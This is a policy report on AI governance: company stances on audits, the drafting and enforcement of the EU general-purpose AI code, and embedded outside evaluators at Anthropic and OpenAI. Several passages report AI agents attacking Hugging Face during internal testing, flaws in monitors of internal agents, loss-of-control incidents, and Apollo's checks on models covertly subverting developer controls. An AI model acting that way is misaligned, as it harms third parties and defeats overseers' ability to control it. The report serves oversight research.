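The companies' published proposals show how much room there is for a deal. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers.

| Company | Outside audits | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants them, with detailed rules on assessors' independence | Opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal |
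| OpenAI | Thinks every state law should require them | Sees state laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Wants yearly audits by established audit firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft, in a 2023 proposal | Would make outside testing part of a licensing scheme | Criticises the current patchwork |
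| Meta | Does not mention them | Focuses on cooperation between developers and the federal government |

Three of the five therefore support audits, but of different kinds. Google's version would at first resemble the Illinois audit, measuring a company against its own process. The assessment OpenAI endorsed in the FRONTIER Act would test whether that process is adequate. Anthropic also wants a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He is right that both groups support audits in name, but a bill would have to choose between these versions.

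Anthropic's position on preemption is stricter than that of most trade associations, and it also gives the company's proposal a lot of influence. If Congress uses that proposal to judge whether a federal law should override state laws, Anthropic will have set the standard without a vote. Legislators could still draw on the proposal, particularly for ways to keep assessors independent, and decide for themselves when federal law should override state laws.

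### Prospects in the new Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but little time remained in that Congress, and a bill that hasn't passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. The November midterms then gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which makes the House more likely to pass a bill with stricter audits and a floor. In the Senate, however, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, and in March his White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

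Obernolte's support could bring in other Republican votes, because a Republican co-author makes it easier for them to agree. He may want preemption restored in return. Trahan could try to keep the federal rules as a floor and offer something else, such as longer deadlines or a single federal form that every state accepts. Either concession would reduce companies' costs without stopping states from asking for more.

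At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, expected some progress but questioned how much any law would cover. Keith (2026) also reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they required one. This request is reasonable, but it can delay a law for years because companies hold much of the information needed to write the definition.

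The states are likely to act before Congress. Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes on outside verification, and Fiefia, who is moving to the Utah senate, said lawmakers there were considering compulsory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Each new state law would strengthen the companies' case for a national standard, but would also raise the level of protection a federal bill must match to satisfy the states.

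## How did AI developers take part in writing the European code of practice?

AI developers and hundreds of other participants contributed comments to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote over nine months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code in July 2025 to supplement the AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but largely leaves open how they should do so. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter commit to having outsiders evaluate their most advanced models.

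### A voluntary code under a binding law

Under the Act, every company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties.

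The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show that it does so some other way. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

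Developers could not escape regulation by blocking the code, because the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. In the agenda-setter model, these rules are the default outcome, and the prospect of them gave companies a reason to help produce a code they could accept. The pressure was not very strong, because officials would have needed time to write the rules and could not fine anyone until August 2026.

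### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies that provide these models, organised the work. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake and AI researcher Matthias Samwald chaired the work on safety and security with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chairs issued drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and participants commented on them in writing and at meetings. The Commission had wanted a final text by May 2025 but published it on 10 July, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

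The March draft contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risk. It had no key performance indicators to measure how well a company kept each commitment. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. The AI Office would have fewer fixed measures for judging companies' reports, even though companies would have to report more.

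Anyone who had registered could join the working groups, but AI developers also had their own sessions. With the third draft, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and to member state representatives. The chairs planned more workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the Commission's announcement, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

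Separate sessions are defensible because a company is more likely to discuss its security when its competitors and critics are not listening. But if the company exaggerated the difficulty of a test, nobody from outside would be there to contradict it.

### The clause on outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the code, so a company that wanted to test its own models had a good reason to oppose it during drafting.

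The March draft included a separate commitment on outside assessment, under which companies would obtain an independent assessment before releasing a model unless they could deem it sufficiently safe. The final safety chapter has only ten commitments and keeps this requirement in an appendix. The move made little practical difference, because one of the chapter's main measures requires companies to follow that appendix when they evaluate a model.

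Under the final wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk before putting the model on the market, in addition to running their own tests. The chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Companies must also look for other systemic risks.

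An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and can reach its own conclusions. It must also have expertise in the risk and good information security, and promise to protect commercial secrets. The company must give it adequate access, information, time and resources. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most risks and methods. It also lists kinds of access that may be appropriate, such as access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

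A company can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exception, the company must:

- foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk;
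- know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The exception mostly helps with smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases three models of different sizes together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, it has very little left to do for those two. This seems sensible, since a weaker model with the same safeguards should not need a month of outside testing.

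A model qualifies as a reference model if it was already on the market when the Commission published the code, as long as the company understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptably dangerous. It can qualify without any outside evaluation, so a company could compare a new model with an old one that only its own staff had tested. Such a comparison will not usually help with a new flagship model, because flagships normally score higher than earlier models.

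The second exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it also decides how much the missing evaluation matters.

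The exceptions can also combine. Suppose a company finds no evaluator for its flagship model, judges the risks acceptable, completes the rest of the process and sends its report to the AI Office. That model can then serve as the reference for smaller ones, and outsiders might never test any of them before release. The AI Office would at least know, because the company has to justify each exception it uses in its report.

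After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They generally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Similarly safe models are exempt from this duty too, but a company is not exempt because it failed to find evaluators.

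All of this concerns evaluations of models rather than audits of companies. The chapter mentions outside auditors as one way a company's board could get assurance, but it doesn't require companies to hire them. The Illinois audit focuses on the company instead, so a developer that complied with both would have outsiders test its models for the European code and check its conduct for Illinois.

### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

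The safety chapter gives the AI Office much more information than the public.

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | The full text, within five business days of its approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| The report on each model | The full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | A summary on the same condition, with general descriptions of the results and safeguards |
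| Outside evaluation | Any available reports, the access evaluators had and why the company chose them, or the reasons for having none | Nothing specific |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing specific |

The report to the AI Office must include the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Officials can ask for more. The samples let them check whether a model really failed a dangerous task or a software fault stopped it, which scores alone would not show. Companies may remove material from the report only if national security law requires it.

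Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information from the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. They have to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, which gives them a lot of discretion. California's SB 53 requires most of the same developers to publish frameworks anyway. Outside evaluators can sometimes publish information that companies leave out, since the code lets them control the publication of their own findings, subject to confidentiality agreements.

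### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, had more access than others and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

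Reporters Without Borders had already left the consultations, denouncing the "exorbitant weight of industry" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act had also objected that the March draft made it voluntary to assess several systemic risks. The final chapter only partly addresses the members' objection. Companies must consider threats to fundamental rights and democracy when they look for risks, but only the four named risks are automatically on every company's list.

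In June, the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), they argued that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Later that month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

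The groups said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission's public statements defended the process in general terms. In March it had stressed that all participants could join the working groups. In July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the code as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, and her remark was unlikely to reassure the groups.

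The chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts over several rounds. They acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They defended the text more than the process, and didn't address how much time each group got with the drafters.

Nobody seriously disputes that developers had separate sessions, but it is harder to tell what the sessions changed. The performance indicators were removed and the list of compulsory risks was narrower than some legislators wanted, though the American government was also pressing the Commission, including in a letter opposing the code. The clause on outside evaluators is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, because it goes further than Article 55 and still reached the final text. As in the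 EPA rulemakings that Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied, officials depended on the companies for information, and the available records do not show which meeting led to which edit.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are small European firms that probably have no model covered by the safety chapter. The list included none of the leading Chinese developers.

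Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It must still meet the Act's requirements on both subjects, but has to prove compliance in another way. The chapter xAI signed contains the duty of outside evaluation, which suggests that this duty was not its main obstacle.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has a point that the code goes beyond the Act on outside evaluators, whom Article 55 does not mention. Its complaint about uncertainty is weaker, since a company that refuses the code has less idea of what the Commission will accept. Meta had lobbied for changes to the text before rejecting it, so taking part in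 the drafting did not commit the company to the result.

Signatories continue to have a role through the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to discuss how to apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. This is a sensible way to settle practical questions, but words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot open to interpretation, and the companies with the most at stake will take part in the discussions.

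### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies had two years to make models already on the market comply. In May 2026 the Commission still relied on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

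On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models itself, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks and uses its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

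The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how official tests would work. The Commission may ask for all the access that a company's own employees have, including access to the model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It may also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These powers go well beyond the access that companies promise outside evaluators in the code.

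The AI Office may struggle to use them often. In 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. With 40 people working on safety, the Office will depend heavily on evaluations that companies arrange.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje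 ryzyko"* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

The safety questions covered how companies had used outside evaluators, and came with guidance from the AI Office on how to run an outside evaluation. The guidance came late for companies that had signed the code a year earlier. In June 2026 the Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence an evaluator should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). A company that chose a poorly qualified evaluator before then could argue, with some justification, that the official requirements were unclear.

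The summer's hacking incidents made the questions more urgent. The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents, which happened while the companies were testing their models. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

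Virkkunen also said that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was still analysing the answers. As of 9 November, there was no official finding on whether any signatory had kept its promise to use outside evaluators. Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act itself. If she is right, Meta and the Chinese developers must arrange it too, even though they never signed the code. A company that relied on its own testers could reply that Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Commission would then have to defend its reading, possibly in court.

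## What access do outside assessors get when developers set the terms?

On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. No law required this, so each company could decide what its promise meant. Anthropic's terms came fairly close to the promise on access, and OpenAI's fell well short. Both companies kept a lot of control over what evidence the public would see.

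Most outside evaluators test a model remotely, usually shortly before its release. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer for a time and can use its internal systems, read its documents or question its staff. Some risks are hard to check otherwise, because developers use their most capable models in their own research before selling them. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a check on released products could not have prevented that.

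Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first pledge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that he offered an outside team desks, company laptops, "ongoing access" and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove information from the team's reports if it was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised in a social media post that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

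### What assessors got before the pledges

Earlier arrangements had varied a lot, even within one company. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post.

METR had tried a closer arrangement in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks on site at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The staff member found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day. The visit was a one-off, with no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix something.

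After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits when early drafts of their report left questions open. They still could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

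The same two organisations tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

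The two OpenAI reviews took place in the same summer under different publication rules. METR could explain in the Hugging Face report how much the redactions mattered, but the evaluators in the monitoring review could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not tell whether the summary left out something important. Both reviews uncovered problems, which is a good argument for giving assessors access. The difference in rules also shows why assessors need to settle their right to publish before they start.

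### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The accord specifically mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
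- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It does not define who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, or what the report must cover. Companies do not have to publish the results. A company could hire a firm for a week, show it very little, keep the report secret and still claim to have met the third commitment.

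The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes this flexibility, including the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. It also notes an argument that the accord might be enforceable because the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public promises. But the commission would have to show that a company had broken its promise, which is difficult when the promise is so vague. The institute acknowledges that nobody has settled which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action.

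The companies agreed with officials on 3 December that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would introduce controls, according to CNA (2026). They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

Under this timetable, auditors can start a month before the standard they will audit against is finished. That might be useful if they help find gaps in the draft. But the companies will write the standards themselves, so an audit may check only whether they follow their own rules, as in Illinois. State officials there will at least receive the report.

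### Three yardsticks for a good assessment

People who study or carry out assessments have published several proposals for good terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared six days after the pledges, as an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions. Evaluators should control what they write and have no significant business with the developer. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees in comparable roles, including private conversations with staff.

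Under the fifth condition, a company needs a special reason to keep records from the evaluators if its own risk team can read them, which gives outsiders a simple way to test a refusal. The letter allows some reasons, such as protecting customers' data. It also lets companies redact published reports to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, but doesn't define when an interest becomes critical.

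Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, organise outside evaluation around seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem. They recommend that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend.

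Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test systems, question staff and read documents, because each source can reveal gaps in the others. For example, a written policy might require someone to review every warning from a monitoring system. Evaluators could check the logs to see whether this happened, and the person who does the reviews might explain that half the warnings arrive overnight, when nobody is working. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may become more guarded when evaluators are around, or move their discussions elsewhere.

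They prefer evaluators to have a continuous presence at the company, with additional investigations after serious incidents. A fixed visit is easy to plan, but companies change their models and safeguards so quickly that its findings soon go out of date. If the developer can choose when to invite evaluators, it may do so when it expects a good result. They recognise that evaluators who stay for a long time may become too friendly with the company, and suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere review the evaluators' findings.

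Under the remaining recommendations, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and say whether any redactions affect their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. Later agreements would also let evaluators take the worst cases to a government body if the company fails to act.

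Apollo Research has published norms for its own conduct. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. It also argues that outsiders should examine how a developer trained a model, because the finished model might hide a tendency that was visible earlier in training. They would look at versions saved during training, the tasks and rewards used, and how the company responded to warning signs.

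Assessors wrote or signed much of this advice, and they would gain work and influence if companies followed it. Apollo, for instance, intends to carry out the training assessments it recommends. But the advice doesn't only serve assessors' interests, because several of the conditions also restrict them, such as the ban on payments that depend on their findings.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally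 privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic says it withholds the designs because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share them after internal approval if the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. To limit leaks, METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

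The team can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms probably resulted from hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, and a source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR had proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions.

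Anthropic can honour its pledge through METR, but most of its other evaluators will work under much tighter control. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

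METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still withhold. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

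According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The report may have been covered by a separate agreement. But even the narrower categories might have allowed most of the redactions, because Amodei's list of them includes commercially sensitive information, and nearly everything about how a company speeds up its research could help a competitor.

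Readers of the report have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which is a limitation because another expert might have read the redacted evidence differently. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. But METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the summary from OpenAI's summer pilot had no comparable information.

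### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October, before it had announced any terms. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

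Korbak said a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

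According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the company's explanation a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the dismissed researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking openly.

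OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not describe what the researchers had done, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

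Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to assessors could still share something the company had not approved. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely, since METR was among the assessors it announced in November.

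The episode could still make assessments less useful. An employee who notices a problem now has to wonder whether telling an assessor about it is part of the job or could get them fired. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce that fear and give the company a fairer basis for acting against someone who did leak secrets.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These could include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

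| Assessor | What it examines | How the work is arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of monitoring has preliminary agreement |
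| Transluce, a research organisation | What OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training leave out | Assessment of OpenAI's existing tests |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise while a model is in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the clearest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are a good basis for an assessment because each could turn out to be false. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and saved versions, relevant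 training data, records of changes made during training, and access to researchers. It can limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

Apollo will decide what its two reports conclude. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

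The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

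Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team cut a test short to meet a deadline. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If there are no logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can only disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, which is reasonable, but it also gives the company the most control where its records are worst. And if OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer in advance, she may not want to talk once the company knows about the conversation.

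### The researchers' objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Assessors who can ask only about the systems they already know of may miss a problem that staff discuss every day.

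Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He is one of the dismissed researchers and has a personal dispute with the company, but his criticism rests on published terms that anyone can compare with the promise. Mowshowitz, an independent writer, also concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment, but he was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work when nobody was forcing it to.

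Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire may do excellent research, but its main readers will be the developers whose models it examines, so its work is closer to technical help than to an independent check.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

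The point about standards is only partly right. No official standard exists, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. The Forum also wrote in its letter that METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of a more detailed standard, and OpenAI then hosted two of the three. OpenAI can argue more convincingly that it is at an early stage. Six people could not use unlimited access anyway, and Charnock and colleagues themselves accept shorter reviews when companies are trying out a new kind of assessment or evaluators are short of staff, provided these reviews lead to continuous ones.

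OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for caution. California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Documents shared with outside assessors can end up in court, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to know who was telling the assessors what. This might explain the restrictions, but they are still incompatible with employee-like access.

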